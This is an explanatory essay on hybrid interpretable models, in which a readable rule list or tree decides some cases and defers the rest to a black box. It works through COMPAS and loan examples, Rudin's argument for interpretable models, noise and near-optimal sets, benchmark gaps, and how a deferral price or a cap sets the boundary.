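# Using an interpretable model to show where a black-box model is needed

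## What the front end does and why it might be trusted

A hybrid interpretable model combines two prediction models. One is an interpretable model, which is small and simple enough that a person can follow exactly how it reaches each prediction. The other is a black-box model, whose workings a person cannot follow because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Every input goes first to the interpretable model, called the front end, which either makes the prediction or passes the input to the black box. Researchers have tried the design mostly on tables of data about people, such as court records, census answers and medical tests, where someone may have to justify a decision to the person it affects.

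The front end's rules also determine which inputs go to the black box, so anyone who reads the rules can see where the system relies on a model that nobody can follow. Those inputs may not need a black box, though, because a different simple model might handle them.

### A three-rule example

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, trained the following hybrid to predict whether a person with a criminal record will reoffend within two years. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reuse it as their illustration.

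```
if       no prior crimes and age 30 or over          then will not reoffend
else if  more than 5 prior crimes and age 24-30      then will reoffend
else if  1-3 prior crimes and age 30 or over         then will not reoffend
else     ask the random forest
```

The data come from COMPAS, a dataset of 6,150 records from Broward County, Florida. The dataset is named after a proprietary risk score that US courts use. The black box is the random forest on the last line, which combines the outputs of too many decision trees for a person to follow at once.

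For a 45-year-old with two prior crimes, the first rule does not apply because the person has prior crimes, and the second does not apply because two are too few. The third rule matches, so the system predicts that this person will not reoffend, without running the forest. A 22-year-old with one prior crime matches none of the three rules, so the case goes to the forest, which returns a prediction that nobody can trace.

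Even for the 22-year-old, though, a reader can see why the case went to the forest, because no rule in the list applies to anyone under 24. The only other people the rules leave to the forest are those between 24 and 30 with five or fewer prior crimes and those over 30 with four or more. The three rules decide 42.7% of cases. The whole system is 68.1% accurate on held-out data (labelled examples used only for checking, not training), which is better than the forest alone.

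### Definitions

Ferry and colleagues define a hybrid model as a triple ⟨h_c, h_s, Ω⟩, where h_c is the complex model, h_s is the simple model and Ω is the region of possible inputs in which the simple model operates. For an input x, the prediction is

h_s(x) if x lies in Ω, and h_c(x) otherwise.

Ω is the covered region, and everything outside it is the deferred region, where the front end passes inputs to the black box instead of predicting. A rule list supplies two parts of the triple, because its rules give the predictions and the inputs that match at least one rule make up Ω. But the general definition allows Ω to be any set of inputs, including one that nobody could describe.

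Coverage, which several papers call transparency, is the share of inputs that the front end decides itself. On a dataset of n examples, it is the number of examples in Ω divided by n. The deferral rate is one minus coverage, so it is 57.3% in the COMPAS example. The system is just the black box at coverage 0 and just the interpretable model at coverage 1. Because coverage is an average, it can hide large differences between demographic groups, as Jabbar Zare and colleagues found.

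The remaining term describes what a person in the covered region receives. An explanation is sufficient if every input that fits it gets the same output. Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with loans in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a salary of 15,000 but lends to someone with a salary of 10,000, the explanation is not sufficient. A sufficient explanation can still be too narrow to use. An applicant can do little with the information that the problem was a credit utilization of exactly 34.12%, but can plan around a threshold of 20%.

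In a rule list, a sufficient explanation usually has to include the earlier rules that did not match as well as the one that did. For example, another hybrid from Ferry and colleagues predicts employment from census data on Texans. Its second rule predicts that men listed as a husband in the household have a job, and its third predicts that older people born in the country do not. An older, native-born husband with no disability fits the third rule, but the second rule applies first, so the model predicts that he has a job. Being older and native-born is therefore not sufficient for a prediction of no job, and the full explanation has to add that the earlier rules did not apply. The COMPAS list avoids this problem because nobody can match two of its rules.

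### The argument for reading the boundary

The case for treating the front end as a guide to where the black box matters runs in four steps:

1. A black box that is the most accurate model overall need not be the most accurate everywhere.
2. Where a simple model does as well, it can take over.
3. The readable model makes the decision to defer, so people can read that decision too.
4. The deferred region therefore shows people where they are accepting opacity in return for accuracy.

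Wang and Lin (2019) hypothesize in *Hybrid Predictive Model* that a simpler model is as accurate as the black box, or almost as accurate, in some region of the input space. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, illustrates the idea with a hospital, where a nurse or a resident can diagnose a patient with textbook symptoms about as well as a senior doctor can, and specialists are saved for the irregular cases. The introduction to the journal version, *Hybrid Predictive Models* (Wang and Lin, 2021), is more cautious. There the simple model replaces the black box on a subset of data where it is "comparably accurate", and whether such a subset exists must be determined for each dataset.

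Quite a few datasets do seem to have a region where an interpretable model can replace the black box with little or no loss of accuracy. On two census datasets, one about income and one about employment, Ferry and colleagues used an interpretable model for about 70% of cases and matched the accuracy of the black box alone. This held for all three types of black box they tried. They call the black box "overkill" in such regions. Frost and colleagues report a similar result with mammograms, where three short rules handle 63% of the test cases and a neural network handles the rest. The first rule classifies a mass as benign if its shape is round and its margin is circumscribed. The combined model is 79% accurate, which is within one percentage point of the neural network alone.

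In the mammogram test, the hybrid and the network give identical answers on deferred cases, because the method learns its rules around a fixed black box. Any difference in accuracy must come from the 63% of cases that the rules decide, so an overall gap of less than one percentage point means a gap of less than about 1.6 points on those cases. This is good evidence that the rules can replace the network there, but the gap is an average, and the network could still have been more accurate on some groups of those cases.

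Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) point out in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that the interpretable model always makes the decision to defer, so that decision is itself interpretable. This distinguishes hybrids from older research on "learning to reject" and "learning to defer", where a classifier may decline to answer or hand a case to a human expert. The mathematics is much the same, but that research aims to reduce mistakes on uncertain cases and does not require the deferral rule to be readable.

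The step fails if something other than the readable model does the routing. Frost and colleagues explain why. Suppose a separate gate sends one person to the rules, which return a prediction and an explanation. A second person fits the same explanation, but the gate sends that person to the black box, which returns the opposite prediction. The explanation was not sufficient to determine the prediction, and neither person could have known that. For this reason, Frost and colleagues classify most earlier hybrids, including the one by Ferry and colleagues, as lacking sufficiency. That is fair to the general triple, in which Ω can be anything, but it seems too harsh on the COMPAS list, where the rules themselves are the gate and the full path through them determines the prediction.

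Frost and colleagues describe the front end as splitting the population into an easier part, which gets both accuracy and explanations, and a harder part, which gives up explanations for accuracy. Ferry and colleagues suggest that an organization could certify the rules once for the covered region, which holds most cases when coverage is high, and have a committee of domain experts verify the remaining opaque decisions.

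The conclusion is sound as a claim about where the black box operates, but the earlier steps don't support it as a claim about where the black box is needed. They show that people can see where the boundary runs, but give little evidence about why it runs there. In a toy example, Ferry and colleagues draw four hybrid models that give the same output for every possible input but have four different covered regions. If one hybrid defers an input that another covers, a simple model can produce the same answer, so that input did not need a black box.

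### How this differs from explaining a black box afterwards

The more common way to make a black box somewhat interpretable is to keep using it for every prediction and fit a second, simpler model to its behavior. LIME, a widely used example, fits a linear model around a single prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would equal it and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader does not know which cases those are. Schwartz and colleagues similarly object that users of local explanations typically do not know how accurate the approximation is or how far from the original input it holds.

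High agreement can also be misleading. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so an explainer could reproduce the predictions quite well with a rule about race, even though the model never uses race. A judge or defendant who read that rule would get a false account of the decision.

A hybrid avoids these problems on covered inputs because the rules make the decision there. Wang calls this "100% fidelity". The explanation is exact because the rules replace the black box on these inputs, so what the black box would have predicted for the 45-year-old no longer matters. For the same reason, the rules explain nothing about the black box. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) say in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* that their hybrid is not an explainer, and that they built it to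 compete with the black box and replace it locally. For deferred inputs, a user gets either no explanation or an approximate one. Wang and Lin suggest running an ordinary explainer on those inputs, which brings back all the difficulties above.

*Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes another design, which adds a black-box correction to every prediction and so has no deferred region to examine.

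### Three meanings of "needed"

When someone says that a front end shows where a black box is needed, they could mean any of three things:

- This simple model fails here.
- No simple model of acceptable size succeeds here.
- The black box does succeed here.

The weakest claim is that this simple model fails, which is close to the wording of the early papers. In Wang's system, the rules fail to decide on an input that matches none of them. But a rule list can fail to decide for reasons that have little to do with how difficult the case is. The algorithm behind the COMPAS example picks from a pool of 230 short candidate rules and has a setting for minimum coverage. Its objective penalizes every extra rule, so the algorithm lengthens the list only to reach that minimum. The 22-year-old goes to the forest because other rules reached the minimum with a lower objective value, which doesn't show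 that no rule works for people under 24.

Showing that no acceptable simple model would succeed requires knowledge of models that nobody built. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing it. The paper studies decision trees that can defer at some of their leaves, and scores each tree by its errors, its size and a penalty for each deferred input. If a tree has the best possible score, replacing any of its deferrals with a readable prediction must make the score worse. This guarantee depends on the penalties and covers only single trees. Heile and colleagues also train a second tree on the cases the first one defers, which gives readable predictions for some of them. They fit their trees with a fast method that does not certify the result as optimal.

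The black box may also fail where every simple model fails, because the data there may be too noisy for any model to predict well. The COMPAS boundary doesn't show whether this happens, because Ferry and colleagues chose the rules before they trained the forest. Their objective assumes the black box will get every remaining case right, except where two people with identical features have different outcomes. Some other methods do compare the black box with the simple model. Schwartz and colleagues, for example, let a leaf defer only if the black box's errors on the training cases in that leaf, plus a penalty for deferring, come to less than the tree's own errors.

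Even that comparison can mislead, because a black box may appear accurate on training cases that it has partly memorized. Heile and colleagues warn that a hybrid will tend to defer those cases to the black box, since a simple model cannot match the inflated performance. In their experiments, the black box's test error on deferred cases was sometimes more than ten times the simple model's test error on covered cases. Some of that gap is expected, because the deferred cases are supposed to be the hard ones. Testing whether the black box is needed would require comparing it with a simple model on the same deferred cases, using held-out data.

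A black box is strictly needed only where it succeeds and no acceptable simple model does. The front end's rules alone cannot establish either condition. Testing both requires other simple models to compare with the front end and labelled outcomes for the cases it defers. The easiest check is to see, before anyone builds a hybrid, whether one interpretable model can match the black box on every case.

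## Testing whether a black box is needed at all

To test whether a black box is needed, a developer trains the best available interpretable model and the best available black box on the same data and compares their accuracy on held-out data. Either model may do better by chance on a single split of the data, so the developer repeats the comparison over several splits. If the interpretable model is as accurate as the black box, the developer can use it for every case.

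On the COMPAS data, this test would probably have made the random forest unnecessary. Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, list COMPAS among the datasets where a small decision tree reaches black-box accuracy, in this case with only five leaves (the end points where a tree makes its predictions). Rudin prints an even simpler model for the same county's records:

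```
if       age 18-20 and male                  then arrest within two years
else if  age 21-23 and 2-3 prior offenses    then arrest within two years
else if  more than 3 prior offenses          then arrest within two years
else     no arrest
```

The hybrid sent the 22-year-old with one prior crime to the forest. On this list, the same person reaches the last line and gets a readable prediction of no arrest. Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS score, which uses more than 130 factors.

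### Rudin's argument

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over whether models become less explainable as they become more accurate. Some expect this trade-off, while others hold that it is uncommon in practice. Rudin, who takes the second view, calls it a myth that a trade-off *necessarily* exists, and complains that the belief has led many researchers to give up on interpretable models without trying to build one.

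One of her examples is a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The axes have no units, and the curve is not based on data. Another is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organizers did not expect an interpretable model to predict loan defaults as well as a black box, so they told entrants to build a black box and then explain it.

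In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven kinds of model on FICO's data. Boosted trees were 72.3% accurate, and an eight-layer neural network was 72.2% accurate. An interpretable model that adds up risk scores in two layers was the most accurate, at 73.8%. A single tree with seven leaves, which took 8.1 seconds to find, reached about 72%.

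Rudin limits the claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a count of prior arrests, rather than the raw pixels of a photograph. She accepts that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, though she had not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

She suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would in effect make the test in this section compulsory.

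### Why noisy data favor simple models

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language but argues that they cannot dominate noisy problems, where two cases with identical features can have different outcomes. For example, whether someone reoffends may depend on whether they find a job next month, which no court record contains. Recognizing objects in photographs is not noisy in this sense, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair.

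Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain how noise leads to simple models in four steps:

1. **Noise makes errors more variable.** Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and then 20% of the labels flip at random. Its measured error rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. An error rate of e has variance e(1 − e), so the variance goes from 0.09 to about 0.19.
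2. **Variable errors make overfitting worse.** Semenova and colleagues prove a bound on how far a good model's true error can exceed its training error. The main term grows with the standard deviation of the errors and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.
3. **The analyst notices and simplifies.** When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the training data) picked shallower trees.
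4. **Good models are more common among simple ones.** Across 19 datasets, the share of models that came close to the best one fell as the researchers allowed more complex trees or linear models.

The last step concerns the near-optimal set, which contains every model of a given kind whose error is almost as low as the best one's. If L(f) is the training error of model f and f* is the best model of that kind, the set is

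{ f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

With θ = 0.01, it holds every model within one percentage point of the best.

A large near-optimal set is a reason to expect a good simple model. The argument, which Rudin and colleagues retell, assumes that every complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ of it, so that the two behave almost alike. If the near-optimal set has room for a ball of radius δ, the complex model at the center of that ball has a simple neighbor inside it, and this neighbor is also near-optimal. A set with room for ten separate balls contains at least ten good simple models. (The same abundance makes the choice of any one model, and of any one boundary, somewhat arbitrary.)

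This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large near-optimal sets rests mostly on experiments. There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4, because "near-optimal" in step 4 means close to the best model *of the same kind*. A family of tiny trees could contain many near-optimal members that all perform worse than a random forest. Only step 3 compares simple models with complex ones, and its experiment compared shallow trees with deeper trees, not with a forest.

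The direct evidence is stronger for the kinds of data Rudin cares about most. Boner and colleagues list eight recidivism and credit datasets, and a tree with 4 to 10 leaves matches black-box accuracy on each.

Noise may also vary within a dataset, and Semenova and colleagues extend their first step to cover this case. A simple model might then be enough for the noisy cases, while a black box would be worth using for cases that are predictable but complicated. A hybrid would suit such a dataset well, but it should defer the complicated cases to the black box rather than those with the most uncertain outcomes.

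### How large the gap is

Heile and colleagues, whose co-authors include Rudin, compared a single tree that never defers with XGBoost, a widely used black box that adds up many decision trees. They report test accuracy on 17 datasets as a mean over five train/test splits, plus or minus one standard error. These are some of their results:

| Dataset | Single tree | XGBoost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
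| Aging | 0.803 ± 0.003 | 0.800 ± 0.003 | −0.3 |
| Abalone | 0.631 ± 0.006 | 0.632 ± 0.007 | 0.1 |
| Heloc | 0.705 ± 0.011 | 0.712 ± 0.011 | 0.6 |
| Adult | 0.860 ± 0.002 | 0.870 ± 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Spambase | 0.925 ± 0.002 | 0.953 ± 0.002 | 2.7 |
| Wine | 0.834 ± 0.002 | 0.886 ± 0.002 | 5.2 |
| Rl | 0.761 ± 0.005 | 0.828 ± 0.003 | 6.6 |

The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the experiment with new splits. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean gives a rough 95% confidence interval. For XGBoost on Heloc, that interval extends about two points either way, so a gap of 0.6 points could easily be chance. On Rl, the gap is more than ten times the combined standard error of the two means, which rules out chance for practical purposes.

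However, two models can differ even when their intervals overlap. Some splits are harder than others, and a hard split lowers both scores. If XGBoost beat the tree by 0.6 points on all five Heloc splits, the gap would be quite convincing despite the overlap. A developer should therefore subtract the two scores within each split and look at the spread of the five differences. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because there are only five splits and they share many of their examples.

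A real gap in accuracy can also be too small to matter. The one-point gap on Adult is well outside the margin of error, but an organization might happily give up that point for a model it can read. When both models are very accurate, though, the gap in accuracy can understate how many more errors one of them makes. On Spambase the gap is less than three points, yet the tree makes nearly 60% more errors than XGBoost (7.5% against 4.7%).

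XGBoost has the higher mean on 16 of the 17 datasets. The gap is under one point on five of those and over two points on six. I don't think these results support a general claim that black boxes have no advantage on tabular data, and Heile and colleagues don't make that claim. They say well-optimized trees close the gap mainly where the data are noisy, and they designed their hybrid for the remaining datasets.

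The gap also sets a minimum for deferral. Sending one case to the black box can correct at most one error, so a hybrid that keeps this tree's predictions on Rl must defer at least 6.6% of cases to match XGBoost. The real figure will be higher, because a short set of rules is unlikely to pick out exactly the cases that the tree gets wrong and XGBoost gets right.

### The case for keeping the black box

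Selbæk and Hammer (2026) respond directly to Rudin in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, and their results lean against her claim. They tuned four kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks, and tested them over 20 random splits of each dataset. Their interpretable model was a spline additive model, which fits one smooth curve per feature and adds up the curves' values.

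They scored the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The black boxes averaged 0.917 and the additive model 0.900, so out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes ranked about 17 more correctly.

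Selbæk and Hammer then tested how much of this performance an explanation could reproduce. They used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, and averaged those shares into one curve per feature. They added up the curves to make a predictor built only from the explanation, which scored 0.895. They conclude that a user can keep the black box's accuracy and still learn almost as much from the explanations as from the interpretable model.

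I don't think the last step follows. A score of 0.895 shows that the curves predict outcomes well, but the person affected wants to know what the black box did. When Selbæk and Hammer compared the same kind of predictor with the black box's outputs, it accounted for about 80% of the variance in those outputs. The remaining 20% or so is a measure of the inaccuracy that Rudin objects to in approximate explanations.

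The 0.017 gap is better evidence, but only against one type of interpretable model, an additive model with one curve per feature. Such a model cannot express an interaction, such as prior crimes mattering more for younger people, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions. A small tree can represent some interactions, so the gap might shrink with a different baseline. The gap might also grow, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box and the best one for each dataset could score higher.

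Benchmark results also depend on which datasets are included. Selbæk and Hammer wanted to compare explanation methods, so they favored data with continuous features and dropped two datasets that would have distorted that comparison. One was a German credit dataset, and Boner and colleagues list a four-leaf tree that matches black-box accuracy on German credit data. The other contained telescope readings, on which XGBoost beat a single tree by three points in tests by Heile and colleagues. An average over the remaining datasets is weak evidence of whether a new dataset needs a black box. Selbæk and Hammer say their results do not settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions.

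### How a weak baseline creates a false need

A black box can look necessary simply because the interpretable model it is compared with is poor. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare CART, a tree-building algorithm from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018. CART is greedy, meaning that it chooses the split that looks best at each step and prunes the tree afterwards.

Suppose a machine fails if and only if exactly one of its two valves is open, and all four combinations are equally common. Checking either valve alone doesn't help predict failure, so a greedy algorithm finds no useful first split. A tree with four leaves that checks both valves is always right. An optimizing algorithm can find that tree because it scores whole trees by their training error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce training error by at least one percentage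 point to be worth adding.

Rudin argues that greedy methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. She supports this mostly with argument, though, and mentions a company whose optimized trees reportedly often did no better than CART in 2017. An optimized tree is worth trying, but it may not match the black box's accuracy.

The type of interpretable model can matter even more than the algorithm. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable and compares it with other models by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.638, logistic regression 0.224, a decision tree 0.448 and the new network 0.634. The apparent need for a black box therefore depends on which interpretable model is compared with XGBoost, since the gap ranges from 0.414 to 0.004. On another dataset, logistic regression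 beat the tree by 0.701 to 0.645. The type of model also matters, though less, on FICO's loan data, which Heile and colleagues call Heloc. Their tree scored slightly lower than XGBoost, but in tests by Rudin and colleagues the two-layer additive model scored higher than boosted trees.

It therefore makes sense to try several kinds of interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models built by boosting and formulas found by symbolic regression did best at predicting numerical quantities. Methods that explicitly optimize for small models took significantly longer to train.

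A developer can also appear to close the accuracy gap by defining "interpretable" too loosely. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that shows how much weight each training example had in a prediction. Its best version averaged 82.87% accuracy on 55 datasets, against 83.05% for the comparable black box. But the weights depend on 512 numbers that a neural network computes for each case. A reader can see which training examples counted but can't follow why, so this model would not qualify as a front end under the definition used here.

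A simple model can also do badly because its features are poor. If a linear model uses age as a single number, the predicted risk of reoffending changes by the same amount every year. Rudin points out that the real risk falls with age and then levels off. Even a simple scoring system could follow that shape if it used a few age bands, whereas a black box can learn it from raw age. Comparing the two on raw age would partly measure how much work the developer had put into the features.

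When Rudin was predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the 19th century, she found that the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Larger gains came from reading the models and then correcting the data. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she recalls showing the power company a model that relied on the number of neutral cables. The engineers said that this number did not belong in the model, and the team traced the problem to a flaw in the database.

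## Setting the price of using the black box

When no interpretable model matches the black box on every case, a developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for predictions that people can follow. Most methods for training hybrids express this decision as a number, the deferral price λ, which is the penalty for each deferred case, measured in errors. At λ = 0.05, twenty deferrals count as much as one error.

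### The objective

Ferry and colleagues write the general objective as a sum of three terms. Training looks for the hybrid that minimizes

error rate + γ × complexity + λ × deferral rate.

The error rate is the share of training cases that the whole system gets wrong, whichever model made the prediction. Complexity is the size of the front end, and γ is the penalty per unit of complexity.

Other researchers use much the same objective with different letters, and in one case λ means the complexity penalty:

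| Source | Complexity counts | Complexity penalty | Deferral price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry and colleagues | rules | λ | β |
| Schwartz and colleagues | leaves of a tree | γ | λ |
| Heile and colleagues | splits in a tree | τ | η |
| Wang and Lin | conditions in the rules | α₁ | α₂ |

Wang and Lin subtract a reward for coverage instead of adding a penalty for deferral. The result is the same because the two versions differ only by a constant. They also note that the best front end has no rules and sends every case to the black box if the complexity penalty is far larger than the deferral penalty, and that it decides every case itself if the deferral penalty is far larger.

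### Chow's rule

The deferral price comes from an older problem, in which a classifier may refuse to answer. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for refusing and relates the share of errors to the share of refusals. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, derive the rule for two classes. An error costs 1, a rejection costs c and a correct prediction costs nothing. Let η(x) be the probability that a case with features x is positive. The best prediction is the likelier label, which is wrong with probability min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}. Predicting therefore costs that much on average, while rejecting costs c, so the classifier should reject when

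min{η(x), 1 − η(x)} ≥ c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with a rejection cost of c = 0.2. The classifier predicts "positive" if η(x) is above 0.8, predicts "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. It doesn't need an exact value of η(x), because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same prediction. Cortes and colleagues add that c must be below 0.5, since a random guess has an expected loss of only 0.5 and rejecting at a higher cost would be worse than guessing.

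A hybrid differs from Chow's classifier because the black box still has to predict the deferred case, and it may be wrong. Deferring therefore costs λ plus the black box's chance of error. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove the matching rule for cascades, which save computing time by running a large model only on some inputs. With two fixed models and a cost c for running the larger one, it is best to defer when

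P(larger model is correct | x) − P(smaller model is correct | x) > c.

If the larger model is never wrong, this is Chow's rule again, except for ties.

### Deciding region by region

A readable front end can't make a separate decision for every input. It divides the inputs into regions, such as the leaves of a tree, and treats every case in a region alike. Suppose the division is already fixed. A region contains m of the n training cases, and the simple model makes s errors there while the black box makes b. The region then adds one of two amounts to the objective:

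- s / n if the front end predicts
- (b + λm) / n if the front end defers

Deferring is cheaper when b + λm < s. Dividing by m gives

s/m − b/m > λ.

The front end should therefore defer a region when the simple model's error rate there exceeds the black box's by more than λ. The complexity term drops out because deferring a region doesn't change how many regions there are. The choice in one region also doesn't affect the others, so a developer can check the regions one at a time. Schwartz and colleagues use this rule to convert an ordinary decision tree into one that can defer.

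Suppose a lender has 1,000 past loan applications, and a simple model divides them into four regions:

| Region | Cases | Simple model's errors | Black box's errors | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 20 (4%) | 18 (3.6%) | 0.4 points |
| B | 250 | 25 (10%) | 20 (8%) | 2 points |
| C | 150 | 60 (40%) | 15 (10%) | 30 points |
| D | 100 | 45 (45%) | 43 (43%) | 2 points |

At λ = 0.05, only C has a gap of more than five points, so the front end defers C and decides the rest. Coverage is 85%, and the system makes 20 + 25 + 15 + 45 = 105 errors. The simple model alone would make 150 errors and the black box alone would make 96, so the hybrid achieves most of the black box's reduction in errors while using it for 15% of applications.

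At λ = 0.01, the front end defers B, C and D. Coverage falls to 50%, and errors fall by seven to 98. The data and both models are the same as before, but another 350 applicants now get a decision that nobody can follow. Whether B needs a black box therefore depends on λ.

The full range of prices gives only four different systems:

| Deferral price | Deferred regions | Coverage | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
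| above 0.30 | none | 100% | 150 |
| 0.02 to 0.30 | C | 85% | 105 |
| 0.004 to 0.02 | B, C, D | 50% | 98 |
| below 0.004 | all | 0% | 96 |

Each region's gap in error rates is also its break-even price, and is more informative than the boundary alone. At λ = 0.01, regions B and C fall on the same side of the boundary, but C would stay there even if λ rose to nearly 0.3, while B would switch sides by the time λ reached 0.03.

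Even C's large gap depends on which simple model is used. Suppose that splitting C into two leaves would cut the simple model's errors there from 60 to 20. With γ = 0.01, the extra leaf counts as 10 errors, so the total for the split is 30. The total for deferring C at λ = 0.05 is 15 + 0.05 × 150 = 22.5, so the front end still defers. With γ = 0.001, the total for the split falls to 21, and the front end decides all of C itself. Someone who saw only the boundary at γ = 0.01 would wrongly conclude that these 150 applicants needed a black box, when adding one leaf to the simple model would have been enough.

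The example also shows why deferring the cases where the simple model is least reliable isn't enough. The simple model does worst in D, so Chow's rule with c = 0.42 would reject D and keep C. But the black box is almost as bad in D, perhaps because the outcomes there are mostly noise, and deferring D prevents only two errors. According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, rules based only on the first model's confidence can fail like this when the labels are noisy or when the second model is a specialist that does well on only some inputs. If the second model is equally accurate everywhere, though, the first model's confidence is enough.

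The data can't determine the right λ, because it depends on how bad an unexplained decision is compared with a wrong one, and the lender, its regulator and its applicants may well disagree about that. A single λ also treats every deferral as equally bad, though a mortgage applicant may need an explanation more than someone applying for a small overdraft. The general version of the problem in Cortes and colleagues lets the penalty for deferring vary from case to case, so a lender could in principle set a higher λ for large loans.

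### A price or a cap

Instead of setting a price, a developer can cap the deferral rate and minimize errors within the cap. A cap makes sense if, for example, staff must review every black-box decision and have time for only 10% of applications. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, covers methods that fix a maximum rejection rate and others that fix a maximum error rate.

A cap on deferral can lead to a quite different boundary. With a 10% cap, the lender may defer at most 100 applications. Region C has 150, which is too many. Only region D fits under the cap, and deferring it reduces the errors from 150 to 148.

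No penalty λ for using the black box makes deferring only D the best choice. Counted in errors, the total is 148 + 100λ for deferring only D, 150 for deferring nothing, and 105 + 150λ for deferring only C. Deferring only D therefore beats deferring nothing only if λ is below 0.02, and beats deferring only C only if λ is above 0.86.

Here the cap produces a misleading map. A reader who sees D deferred might assume that the black box helps most there, when in fact C was too large to fit under the cap. This happens because the front end has to defer all of a region or none of it. Jitkrittum and colleagues, whose deferral rules can treat each input separately, note that a cap and a price are equivalent under mild assumptions about the data.

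The lender could get around the problem by deferring a random two-thirds of C, which would avoid about 30 errors, but the explanations in C would no longer be sufficient. The lender would do better to look for a readable rule that divides C into smaller regions.

Schwartz and colleagues show that setting a price can miss some of the best trade-offs between deferral and error. Any hybrid that is optimal at some price is also optimal under a cap equal to its own deferral rate, so a price never selects a hybrid that makes more errors than its deferral rate requires. But if we plot every hybrid with its deferral rate on the horizontal axis and its error rate on the vertical axis, and pull a string tight underneath the points, a price can find only the hybrids that touch the string. A hybrid above the string may still have the fewest errors for its deferral rate, but at every price some other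 hybrid has a lower sum of error rate and price times deferral rate.

Their smallest example has seven cases with two yes/no features. The label is 1 exactly when the features are equal, the black box is always right, and the front end may split on only one feature. The best options are:

- defer nothing and make 3 errors
- defer 3 cases and make 2 errors
- defer 4 cases and make 1 error
- defer all 7 cases and make no errors

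If the cap is three cases, the best hybrid makes two errors. No price produces that hybrid, and the only price-based solution within the cap makes three errors. With seven cases in total, the extra error raises the error rate by about 14 percentage points. Schwartz and colleagues bring the difference close to 25 points by adding more cases in the same pattern.

But they built these datasets to make the difference large, and on many randomly generated datasets it was much smaller or zero. When they converted ordinary trees on real data, the overall scores with a price and with a cap differed by less than 0.3 points. They consider a price a reasonable substitute when a cap would take too long to compute. A cap is harder because the regions share the same limited space, which makes the choice a knapsack problem (choosing items of different weights and values to fit in one bag). A single tree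 that is already built usually has few enough leaves to solve the problem exactly.

The stronger practical argument for a cap is that it gives control over coverage. In the loan example, coverage jumps from 85% to 50% as the price passes 0.02. Ferry and colleagues found a similar jump when they tested Wang's 2019 rule-set method on the Adult income data. Coverage went from 0 to about 50% at a price near 0.01. The method searches partly at random, so repeated runs at the same price could also end with very different coverage.

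HybridCORELS, the algorithm behind the COMPAS rule list, requires a minimum coverage and uses a price only to break ties. In the experiments, the price was so low that sending the entire dataset to the black box would incur at most half the penalty of one error. The coverage requirement applies to the training data, but coverage on held-out data was very close to the required minimum.

### Which model to train first

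The region rule compares two finished models, but a developer has to train one of them first. Ferry and colleagues distinguish two orders.

In the usual order, the developer trains the black box on all the data and then builds a front end for it. The black box's predictions are known by then, so the front end's training can apply the region rule directly. The front end can also correct the black box by adding a rule for a group that the black box gets wrong. This order works with a black box that already exists. Wang and Lin's method uses only the inputs, the true labels and the black box's predictions, so a vendor could take part without revealing how its model works.

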